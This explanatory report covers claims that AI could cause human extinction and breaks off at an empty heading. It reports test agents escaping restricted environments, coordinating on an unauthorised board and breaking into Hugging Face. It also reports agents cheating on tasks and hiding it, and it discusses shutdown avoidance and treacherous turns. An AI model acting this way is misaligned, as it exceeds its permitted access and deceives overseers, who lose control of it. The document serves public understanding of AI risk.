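# Warnings that AI could cause human extinction, and why the companies that give them keep investing

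## What does it mean to say that AI could end humanity?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds computer systems to do work that normally requires human thought, such as writing, programming or scientific research. Some people in the field believe that future AI systems could kill every human or permanently end human control over the future. Others think this is far-fetched. Several of the people who give this warning run companies that build AI systems.

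On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence for scientists and public figures to sign. Those who signed agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", on a level with dangers like pandemics and nuclear war. They included the chief executives of three AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

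All three companies have kept building AI. In November 2026 Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its first public sale of shares, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). In the prospectus, the document in which a company must tell investors about its risks, Anthropic wrote that sufficiently advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks".

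Whether the signatories contradicted themselves depends partly on what they agreed to. The sentence they signed contains no probability, date or account of how people would die, and signing it did not commit anyone to stop building AI. A signatory could think extinction by AI quite improbable and still want preventing it to be a high priority, just as a person can want governments to prepare for nuclear war without expecting one.

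### The companies

A model is the trained program that runs a product such as a chatbot, and a frontier company builds the most capable models. Five of these companies matter most to this report.

OpenAI, which Altman runs, makes ChatGPT. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes the Gemini models. Anthropic makes Claude. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) recounts that seven OpenAI employees, including Amodei, left to start Anthropic as a company that would put safety more clearly first. Meta is the parent company of Facebook. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that none of Meta's leaders had signed the extinction statement. Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, and two of its co-founders signed the statement.

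These companies are rivals but also do business with one another. Anthropic rents computing power from Musk's company, listed in the prospectus as SpaceXAI, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

### What could happen to people

Extinction means that every human dies. An engineered disease that left no survivors would cause it. A disease that killed nine people in ten would be the worst event in history but not extinction, because some eight hundred million people would remain and might rebuild.

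Existential catastrophe is a wider category that includes extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. For example, humanity might survive under a worldwide dictatorship that used AI to watch everybody so closely that nobody could ever overthrow it. "Existential risk", or "x-risk", properly means the risk of any existential catastrophe, though many writers use it more narrowly. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Tim Gowers (2026) says he will use "x-risk" only for extinction by AI.

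Disempowerment means that humans survive but permanently lose the power to decide their own future. For instance, AI systems might run the factories, courts and armies, with no way for people to regain control by voting or fighting. That would be an existential catastrophe but not extinction. This term, too, is used inconsistently. In the 2023 press release, Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, listed "disempowerment" among the immediate risks of AI, next to misinformation, so he presumably meant something milder.

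### How it might come about

Writers on the subject mostly worry about two routes to these outcomes. One is misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to do harm. Anthropic's prospectus gives cyberattacks and the design of biological weapons as examples.

The other is loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' wishes and nobody can correct or stop them. One example would be a system that copied itself onto computers around the world faster than anyone could find and delete the copies. An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 partly fits this description. The company was testing agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, and some of them got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's staff had not wanted this and realised only afterwards what had happened. They then moved to contain the agents, which would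 no longer work in a full loss of control.

Misuse and loss of control call for different defences. Anthropic limits who may use its strongest capabilities, which helps guard against a would-be terrorist but not against a model that goes wrong while an honest employee is using it.

Preventing that kind of failure depends on alignment, which means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. If a programmer asks a model to make software pass its tests, an aligned model fixes the software, while a misaligned one might delete the tests and report success. In the summer of 2026, a number of OpenAI's agents similarly cheated on tasks they could not complete honestly, and tried to hide it.

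How much a misaligned system could do depends on how capable it is, and three more terms describe capability:

- Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system about as capable as people at most mental work. It could do an accountant's job one week and a translator's the next. Definitions vary, and companies and their critics argue over whether a given model meets them.
- Superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. It would be a better virologist than any virologist and also a better negotiator than any diplomat. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not superintelligent, because it can do nothing else.
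- Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. A model might invent a better training method, and the successor trained with it might find a better one still.

Recursive self-improvement has a partial counterpart today. According to the Los Angeles Times, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. People still do this research, so it is some distance from AI improving itself without them.

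Most of the extinction warnings are about superintelligence, which does not exist yet. Business Today's *‘AI could end humanity in...’* explains that Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is warning about hypothetical superintelligent systems, not present chatbots. The 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, which also points to recent cases of agents acting on their own in harmful ways. A person who finds today's models unthreatening therefore hasn't yet disagreed with the people giving the warning, because the disagreement is about what comes later and how soon.

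### Three different events

"Everyone dies", "AI takes over" and "things go really badly" are different events, but press reports often fail to distinguish between them. In September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher had publicly resigned, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) listed estimates of over 10% from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, 10 to 20% from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, and 25% from Amodei. These figures don't all refer to the same event. The table shows what each man was talking about, and adds Paul Christiano, formerly OpenAI's head of alignment and now on its board, and Hunter Jay, an Australian entrepreneur whom Capital Brief's *'Everyone dies, or worse'* interviewed.

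| Speaker | Event | Period in the article | Would everyone be dead? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hubinger | AI kills "all humans" | The next decade | Yes |
| Hinton | AI causes human extinction | None | Yes |
| Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | None | Unclear |
| Christiano | People "permanently lose control" of superintelligence | None | Not necessarily |
| Jay | Things "go quite badly" | None | Yes, "or worse" |

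Amodei and Jay used almost the same words. Jay explained that by "quite badly" he meant everyone dying or something worse. The Axios article does not explain Amodei's phrase, which might include a terrible war or a lasting dictatorship. Christiano was the most careful of the five. He expects a permanent loss of control if companies build superintelligence without much better alignment, and says only that "most people could die" in that case. He made a similar distinction in 2023. He gave a probability of about 50%, the figure headlines used, that humanity would have irreversibly damaged its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about 20% that AI would take over.

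Articles also misreport dates and names. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", which, counted from September 2026, ends in 2036. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026), a newsletter article that objects to such figures, quotes him correctly but a few lines later refers to AI destroying us "by 2030". L'Express' *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité*, an article from a French-language Canadian newspaper, seems to attribute the 10% to Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation Hubinger was responding to.

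The distinction matters because arguments that hold for one event can fail for another. Gowers points out that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. That is 0.001 times a world population of a little over eight billion. (The figure assumes a cut of 0.1 percentage points, say from 5% to 4.9%, and counts only people now alive.) The calculation works only because extinction kills everyone, so the number of deaths is known. Nobody can do the same calculation for "really, really badly". Similarly, evidence that a few thousand people would survive almost any disaster is useful for judging the risk of extinction, but it helps very little with the risk of disempowerment, which assumes survivors.

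### The term p(doom)

People in the field often reduce all this to one number, their p(doom), where p stands for probability. It is a person's own estimate of how likely an AI catastrophe is.

The term p(doom) seems to date from May 2009, when a programmer named Tim Tyler used it in a comment on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning whose members took an early interest in AI. Tyler was a sceptic who wanted to know why people had overestimated p(doom) so consistently, and he suspected that some of them wanted attention. He was not writing about AI in particular. His example was the astronomer Martin Rees, who had mentioned a probability of one half in a book about the dangers of this century. L'Express, which relies on a 2023 New York Times article, credits the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky with making the term popular. The term reached a wider public in 2023, after OpenAI released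 GPT-4.

People have never agreed on what counts as "doom". Axios notes that some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Isaac King's essay *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) points out that p(doom), the probability of doom, could also refer to different periods, such as the chance that AI kills us within five to ten years or within 80 to 200 years. It could also mean the chance that we die shortly afterwards if someone builds AGI, or if someone builds superintelligence. King thinks the term is so ambiguous that people who worry about the risk should stop using it.

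An estimate of extinction risk depends on whether it assumes that superintelligence will be built. Suppose a researcher gives a 50% chance that somebody builds superintelligence this century, and a 20% chance that everyone dies if somebody does. Ignoring any route to extinction that doesn't require superintelligence, her overall probability is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, or 10%. If a reporter asks for her p(doom), she can truthfully answer 10% or 20%. A colleague who answers 20% may agree with her completely or may think the danger is twice as great, and the reporter can't tell which from the number alone.

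A usable forecast needs a deadline and an event that people can recognise when it happens. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, takes both requirements from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies prediction. People usually check a forecast by waiting until the deadline to see whether the event has happened, but Harford notes that nobody would be left to confirm a correct forecast of human extinction.

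### Who is an expert

The Center for AI Safety sorted the people who signed its statement into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". Hassabis and Amodei are listed as scientists, while Altman is listed as a notable figure, along with Bill Gates, the environmental writer Bill McKibben and a member of Congress. This division is a reasonable start for separating experts from laypeople. An AI expert is someone who does technical research on AI systems or builds them, and everyone else is a layperson, including most politicians, investors and journalists, even if they have read a lot about AI.

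The claim that AI may kill everyone combines several claims, and no single profession has expertise in all of them. Engineers who train models know more than almost anyone about how fast the models improve and how often they misbehave. Biologists and epidemiologists are better placed to judge whether a pathogen could reach every remote island. Whether Washington and Beijing would agree to switch off a dangerous system in time is a political question, on which an engineer's opinion deserves about as much weight as any other well-informed citizen's. Estimating the overall probability takes yet another skill, and Tetlock found that many experts who make predictions for a living make vague ones and seldom have to answer for the results. Harford reports that Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, the technique behind today's models, has said that "nobody really knows how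 to give a sensible estimate".

Scientists sometimes acknowledge that their expertise does not extend to the risk from AI. Gowers, who won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety in 2026. He says he was not an expert on the risk and joined because he did not know how worried he should be.

Engineers still have an advantage over laypeople, because they have worked with models that nobody outside the companies has seen. But some of an engineer's claims can deserve more trust than others. Axios reports that Hubinger made two claims in September 2026: that the chance of extinction within a decade is above 10%, and that Anthropic has no plan yet for keeping superintelligence under human control. His job is to work on such a plan, so he is in a position to know whether one exists. The percentage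 also depends on guesses about biology, governments and the speed of events, where he has no such advantage.

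## How could AI cause extinction, and which steps are disputed?

The best-known argument that AI could kill everyone concerns loss of control. Writers phrase it in different ways, but it usually comes down to five premises:

1. People can build AI systems far more capable than themselves.
2. Present training methods do not reliably give such systems the aims that their developers intend.
3. Most aims would give a capable system a reason to gather resources and to avoid shutdown.
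4. A system like this could overpower human defences.
5. Everyone would then die, because the system killed people on purpose or because its activities left them nowhere to live.

The argument does not require an AI system that is conscious or hates people. Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* mentions the usual illustration, the "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI whose only aim is to make as many paperclips as it can. It would turn farms and cities into paperclip factories without hostility to people, much as builders pave over an anthill.

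The argument also depends on an unstated assumption that somebody will build the system. If governments banned it and enforced the ban everywhere, all five premises could be true without the system killing anyone.

### A strong version and a weaker one

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the strong version of the loss-of-control argument in their 2025 book. They think losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and Soares is its president.

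The book's title leaves out some conditions, which *Book Review*, a sympathetic discussion of the book, spells out. The claim is that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence under anything like present conditions, using anything close to current techniques. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore do not claim that a safe superintelligence is impossible. The reviewer agrees with them but would put "probably" before "dies".

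Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, base their confidence that humanity would lose partly on a comparison with chess. They think a superintelligence would beat humanity as easily as modern programs beat the best human players. Just as a spectator can predict that the program will win without predicting its moves, they claim to know how a conflict would end without knowing how it would unfold. They are also pessimistic about people's efforts to prevent this outcome. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, quotes a post of 1 April 2022 in which Yudkowsky gave MIRI's new strategy as "death with dignity". The post was ostensibly a joke, but it said that humanity was not going to solve alignment "or even try very hard".

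A weaker version treats each step as likely or merely possible. In *AI Survival Stories* (2026), the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne list four ways humanity might survive. Scientific obstacles might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people might ban the research. If extremely powerful systems did arrive, their aims might not lead them to destroy humanity, or people might be able to detect and disable any systems whose aims would.

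Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. As an invented example, if each has a 50% chance of failing, given that the ones before it have failed, the chance of disaster is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625, or about 6%. If each has a 90% chance of failing, the chance of disaster is about 66%, and if each has a 20% chance, it is below 0.2%. Each chance has to take the earlier failures into account because they probably have common causes. For example, a company in too much of a hurry to align a system properly would probably monitor it badly too.

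Someone who estimated the risk at 6% could have signed the 2023 Statement, so most of the practical case for caution doesn't depend on Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who are among the best-known critics of the extinction argument, object to governments using any such estimate. They republished their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* in 2026 because, they said, nobody had yet derived these numbers from a validated method.

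### Systems more capable than people

Nobody has found a reason why machine ability should stop at the human level. The human brain is limited by the size of the birth canal and a power supply of about 20 watts, but a company can buy more chips, run them faster and make thousands of copies of a model that works. A chess program beat the world champion in 1997, and chess programs have become much stronger since.

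Most objections to this premise are about current methods. Yann LeCun, who used to lead AI research at Meta, shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. In September 2026 the French magazine Alliancy quoted him as calling large language models, the models behind today's chatbots, "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He thinks models that learn mainly from text do not acquire an adequate understanding of the physical world.

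Many researchers have shared his doubts. In 2025, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* cited a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which about three-quarters of the researchers surveyed thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Brookings also argued that language models were no longer improving quickly. That argument now looks wrong, because by March 2026 Anthropic had a model, Mythos, with what Yudkowsky and Soares call "nation-state-level hacking ability".

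LeCun could still be right that language models will hit a limit. A model that is excellent at programming, where a computer can check the answer at once, might remain poor at work whose results are slow or ambiguous. But he is disputing the method more than the destination. According to *Can Humanity Survive AI*, he agrees that human-level AI is coming, and the premise requires only that some method will work. (A wholly new method would fall outside Yudkowsky and Soares's claim, which covers only techniques close to the present ones. It could of course go wrong as well.)

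Narayanan and Kapoor raise a different doubt in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet and reject treating it as "a separate species". They think that some tasks leave little room for superhuman performance. For example, they did not expect AI to forecast elections much better than trained people do, because chance has so much influence on the results. That may well be true of elections, but a system would not need to forecast elections to be dangerous. Being far better than people at hacking, biology and engineering might be enough.

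### Aims that nobody intended

To build a model, developers start with a network of billions of adjustable numbers, set it tasks, and let an automatic procedure change the numbers to improve its scores. The resulting model scores well, but developers have not written its aims into it line by line, and nobody can read them off the numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares describe this process as growing an AI instead of designing one.

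They compare training with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, and sweetness was a good sign of energy. People acquired a liking for sweetness rather than a desire for energy itself. For most of human history nobody could have noticed the difference, but eventually people invented sweeteners with almost no calories. Likewise, a model might acquire an aim that matches its developers' wishes in training but departs from them once the model has more power or faces new circumstances.

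*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes two forms of the problem. One is specification gaming, in which a system follows its instructions literally but in a way its developers did not want. The other is a treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well during training but shows different priorities once it is in use and capable enough.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people would usually notice a system's badly wrong aims while the stakes were low. If a company asked an agent to buy paperclips cheaply and found that it had tried to steal them, the company would be unlikely to put that agent in charge of a factory. LeCun made a blunter version of this point in a public debate with Bengio, saying, "If it's dangerous, we won't build it."

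Specification gaming tends to show up early, and developers already look for it. A treacherous turn is harder to detect, because a system that can recognise a test can behave well until the test ends. Passing then shows only that it can produce the behaviour developers want. LeCun's answer also depends on developers recognising the danger beforehand and on all of them then holding back.

The evolution analogy is good evidence that training could produce unintended aims, but much weaker evidence that it almost certainly will, which the strong version of the argument requires. Engineers can test a model, find out what is wrong with it and train it again, whereas evolution never examined its results or corrected a mistake on purpose.

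### Resources and shutdown

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the third premise in a 2012 paper, *The Superintelligent Will*. He argued that some things, such as money, computing power and continued existence, are useful for almost any aim. An AI system that aims to cure a disease can't do so if someone switches the system off, so it has a reason to prevent this even if it places no value on its own survival.

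In a 2019 Scientific American article, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador objected that intelligence does not bring with it a wish to dominate. They argued that humans have this wish because they evolved as social animals competing for status, and that engineers have no need to build it into a machine. This is a good answer to people who picture AI as a tyrant, but it does not really address Bostrom's argument, which does not rely on instincts. The system he describes seeks power because power would help it achieve its goal.

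A better objection is that many tasks have an end. A program that translates a contract into French is finished once the translation is done, and controlling the world's electricity would not help it. The premise is more plausible for an agent with an open-ended job, such as raising a company's profits every year, and AI companies would most like to sell agents of this kind.

Even if an AI system has a reason to gather resources, that may not be enough reason to seize them. A system that needs more computing power can ask for it, and stealing it would risk shutdown. A system weaker than its operators would therefore usually do better by cooperating, whatever its aims, but that changes if it expects to win a conflict with them.

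### Overpowering human defences

The chess comparison is misleading because chess players start with the same pieces, while an AI system starts with no resources of its own. It runs on chips that belong to somebody else, in a building where people can switch it off, and it depends on people to keep the electricity on.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's capability, which is what it can do, from its power, which is what its surroundings allow it to do. They argue that a highly capable system with no access to bank accounts or laboratories has little power. People decide how much access to grant, and can also audit the system, monitor it, restrict its permissions and install automatic cut-offs. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish thinks that their diagram of the steps between capability and loss of control shows the central disagreement. Shobha Warrier's interviewee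 in *When You Say AI Is Going To End Humanity* (2026) similarly says that somebody has to take "a long set of decisions" before AI can act on the physical world.

One reply is that people will take those decisions because they benefit from them. A company that lets an agent spend money and change its own software will get more work out of it than a rival that requires approval for every step. dkalish points to *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which the United States and China race for superintelligence and set up special economic zones to remove regulations that would slow them down. The scenario doesn't prove that either government would do this, but the motive is plausible for both.

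Another reply is that a system might gain access without permission, by breaking into computers or persuading people to help it. Hinton told the BBC that such a system could "cause complete chaos just by talking to people" (quoted in International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*).

Much depends on how fast AI capability rises. If it rises gradually, companies will see many small failures and can tighten their controls after each one. Recursive self-improvement could compress years of research into weeks, which might leave them very little time to do this. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest if progress is gradual, while Yudkowsky and Soares's applies at any speed, provided that the last step happens before anyone has solved alignment. Engineers can't settle the dispute alone, because it also depends on whether rival companies and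 states would accept the delay that careful controls involve.

### From defeat to extinction

If a misaligned system overpowered every human defence, it might kill people deliberately, because they could switch it off or build a rival. It might also kill them as a side effect, by covering farmland with data centres or by heating the planet with its machinery.

An AI takeover would not necessarily lead to extinction. A system that controlled the whole Earth might keep some people alive because they were useful, or because sparing them required almost no resources. The estimated probability of AI takeover should therefore be higher than that of extinction caused by AI.

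The most careful study of whether extinction is physically feasible is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Michael Vermeer and colleagues. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute that works largely on national security, published it in May 2025. As Vermeer described in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, the team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too numerous, adaptable and widely scattered. They then tried to refute it with three scenarios, in which AI caused a nuclear war, spread pathogens or deliberately changed the climate.

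Nuclear war looked the least likely to kill everyone. Even if all the world's warheads exploded, some people would probably survive the blasts, the fallout and the cold that followed.

An engineered disease was more worrying. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 800,000 alive (0.01% of eight billion), many of them in isolated places. But the team could not rule out that an attacker would find a way to reach the survivors.

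Ordinary global warming would leave some areas habitable, perhaps near the poles. But some greenhouse gases are far more potent than carbon dioxide, and a large enough secret effort to release them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. Such an effort would require heavy industry and would have to go undetected for a long time.

The team judged from these cases that an AI system could cause extinction only if it met four conditions. It would have to aim to cause extinction, gain control of the relevant physical systems, get help from people while hiding what it was doing, and be able to keep running without human maintenance so that it could kill any survivors after society collapsed. Vermeer still thought it plausible that people might build an AI that met all four conditions, even by accident.

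Michael Hiltzik's Los Angeles Times column, *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), goes further than the study. Hiltzik writes that the researchers admitted extinction threats "cannot be ruled out" but thought they probably should be, whereas the study concluded that extinction would be extremely hard to bring about. Vermeer has become more dismissive of people who put numbers on the risk of extinction. He in effect told the column's readers to treat extinction forecasts as "prophecies", because each relies on untestable assumptions about how events would unfold.

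Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies that the study should have considered an AI that already has control. Such an AI would not need to kill everyone in one attack. It could set some people against others, as past governments have done in genocides, and take as long as it liked to find the rest. A few thousand survivors on remote islands would be a serious obstacle to an attacker that had to act before anyone could stop it, but not to an AI that ruled permanently.

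I think this reply works, but only for someone who already accepts that AI could overpower humanity. RAND found that killing everyone would be very hard for a system that still faced human opposition, while the Observatory is describing a system that no longer faces any. The study is therefore stronger evidence against a sudden extinction than against one that follows a long-established takeover.

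It is even less reassuring about catastrophes short of extinction. A pathogen that left 800,000 survivors would not meet RAND's extinction scenario, but it would still kill nearly everyone.

### The agents that escaped in 2026

Until 2026, people who argued about loss of control relied mostly on thought experiments and laboratory demonstrations. They can now also cite some real incidents. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI began escaping their restricted environments in May, were active online in larger numbers in June and started breaking into other companies in July.

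METR investigated the July attack on Hugging Face and published its report on 26 August 2026. OpenAI had meant to isolate about 1,200 agents from one another during a test of their hacking ability. The agents set up an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 of them joined in the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked rather than to steal the answers.

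Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had broken into three real organisations during tests that the company had set up incorrectly.

The incidents are fairly strong evidence that training can produce agents that use means their developers never authorised. They also give some support to the premise about resources. Yudkowsky and his co-authors say that groups of agents worked together to get computing resources and internet access, though nobody had told them to seize either. Singal adds that OpenAI did not notice the break-in until Hugging Face told it, which is a problem for anyone who relies on monitoring to control such systems.

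Sceptics point out that these were hacking tests. Hiltzik says OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards that would have prevented the attack, to see what the agents could do. An agent that hacks when told to is less surprising than one that starts hacking during an unrelated task. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, whom Hiltzik quotes, blames the people who failed to make the tests safe. She thinks talk of rogue agents and scheming swarms is another misleading metaphor in a field that has always used them.

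She may be right about the metaphors, but human error doesn't make the incidents irrelevant, because if AI escaped human control, somebody would almost certainly have made a mistake first. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but still treats the incident as concerning because software can do terrible damage without a will of its own.

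The agents' messages are weak evidence of their aims. Yudkowsky and his co-authors report that the agents investigated "their own mortality". But language models learn from human writing, including science fiction about machines that fear being switched off, and Mounk, in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, raises the possibility that models pick up behaviour from such stories. A sentence about death might reveal an aim or might be imitation. The break-in is better evidence, since it happened whatever the agents meant by their messages.

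The incidents provide very little evidence about the last two premises. No agent defeated a government or stayed out of reach for long after its operators knew what it was doing. Kaplan, a Stanford lecturer who thinks AI may already have reached something like AGI, still ranks extinction by AI alongside an alien landing. According to Axios, systems would have to get much better at planning on their own over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown before they could cause a loss of control. The July agents hid some of their actions and broke into some systems.

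Hubinger said in September that today's chatbots pose a low extinction risk, but keeping current models within set limits has proved difficult. Reuters reported the same month that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

### Misuse

Misuse does not require a misaligned or superintelligent system, because a human supplies the aim. Grey and Segerie write that making a biological weapon has required a team of experts and a lot of money, and that AI might remove these bottlenecks and put such a weapon within reach of one determined person.

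Narayanan and Kapoor are usually calm about AI because they expect it to change the economy slowly, as firms have to build products, reorganise their work and comply with regulations. They acknowledge that this reason is weaker for attackers, who don't have to do any of this. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, their case therefore depends on the balance between attack and defence. A model that finds security flaws can help a criminal exploit them, but it can also help a software company fix them first. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to spend more on society's defences, and they doubt that governments could contain dangerous capabilities for long, because rivals catch up within months.

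The journalist Derek Thompson, whom they were replying to, doubts that defenders will always have time. AI models can develop abilities that their developers did not expect, which he thinks makes AI unlike earlier technologies. Whether he is right probably depends on the danger. A company can send out a software fix overnight, but vaccinating eight billion people would take much longer.

Kaplan calls extinction by AI "a made-up risk" but counts biological warfare among the real existential risks. If he is right about biological warfare, AI that made it easier would increase the risk of extinction, even if AI systems always followed people's instructions.

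Extinction by misuse has one obstacle that loss of control lacks, which is that most people who want to do great harm want somebody to survive, usually themselves and their own side. A state that used AI to design a weapon would try to protect its own population. An attacker who wanted to kill everyone would be extremely unusual and would still face the difficulties that RAND described. Misuse is therefore a more obvious route to a catastrophe with hundreds of millions of deaths than to extinction, though a weapon could spread further than its makers intended.

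### Gradual disempowerment

Humanity might also lose control gradually, without an AI attacking or escaping. In Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, a researcher who co-wrote the 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment* distinguishes this slow route from a sudden takeover by a "rogue AI", and thinks either could end in extinction.

The paper's argument starts from the fact that states need taxpayers and soldiers, and firms need workers and customers. This gives ordinary people some influence even where they have few rights. Governments funded by oil revenue are often less responsive to their citizens because they depend less on taxes. If AI did nearly all the work, every government might end up in that position.

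People could lose control to AI even if no single system misbehaved. A firm would replace its managers with AI because its competitors had done so, and an army would automate its decisions to keep up with a faster enemy. Each step might be sensible for whoever took it. After some decades, people could find that they no longer understood the institutions that ran their lives and had nothing to bargain with.

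This route avoids several of the objections above because it doesn't depend on hidden aims, a sudden jump in capability, or a battle that humans lose. It is also compatible with much of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about slow adoption.

But a slow process gives people time to notice and respond. They could tax AI companies, keep certain decisions for humans by law, or spread ownership of AI widely enough that most people had an income from it. These measures would have to survive pressure from competitors who had not adopted them, and the theory's supporters expect that they would not.

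The path from disempowerment to extinction is also less clear. People without power can survive for a long time, as most people in history did. They would die out only if the economy stopped providing for them, for example because AI-run companies outbid them for land and energy, and nobody who could prevent this had a reason to.

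## Who has warned of extinction, and how did the warning reach the general public?

The worry that people could lose control of thinking machines is about as old as the electronic computer. In a 1951 talk in Manchester, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, the British mathematician Alan Turing said that once machines could think, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". He expected them to take control at some stage, but did not say what would happen to people after that.

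In the journal Science in 1960, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that a machine might pursue the purpose people had given it, too fast for them to intervene, when that purpose was not quite what they wanted. ABC11's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) says he warned that intelligent machines would pursue their own objectives, but his worry was slightly different and closer to what researchers now call alignment. Arthur Samuel, who had written one of the first programs that learned to play draughts, replied in the same journal that a machine has no will of its own and can only carry out its programmers' intentions, and people still make both men's arguments.

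In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, described what is now called recursive self-improvement. He wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines, so it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good was hopeful on the whole, and he began his paper by stating that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

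Few people outside the field paid attention to the warning until 2014, when Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* became a bestseller. That December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". A month later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter calling for research to make AI reliable and beneficial. Thousands of people signed it, including Hawking, Musk and Hassabis. LeCun, who rejects the extinction argument, was able to sign too because the letter did not mention extinction.

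### The letters of 2023 and 2025

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so by the following spring millions of people had used the technology that the warnings were about.

On 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published another open letter. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Bengio and Musk. No leading company paused, and Musk announced xAI that July.

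Hinton left Google at the start of May. He wanted to speak freely about the risks and no longer believed that general AI was decades away (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). He said publicly that Google had behaved very responsibly. People took him seriously mainly because he was warning about the results of his own life's work.

The 2023 Statement followed on 30 May. ABC11 reports that more than 350 researchers and executives signed it. The Center for AI Safety had kept it to one sentence so that people who disagreed about the details could still sign. Its brevity also made it easy to quote. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual speech to the European Parliament.

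In June, Nature's editors criticised the warning, asking people to stop talking about a future doomsday when AI was already causing harm, for example through biased decisions and false information. Their objection is to what the signatories chose to emphasise and does not bear on whether the warning about extinction was right. A government could in principle work on both problems.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further with its Statement on Superintelligence. The signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support for it. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did many people with no connection to AI, including Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, Prince Harry, and a retired chairman of the US Joint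 Chiefs of Staff. More than 100,000 members of the public also signed, but none of the heads of the five frontier companies did.

These signatures showed that the worry had spread well beyond computer science and was not confined to one political party. They are not evidence that superintelligence would be dangerous, since a prince or a political strategist has no special knowledge of it.

### Employees begin to speak

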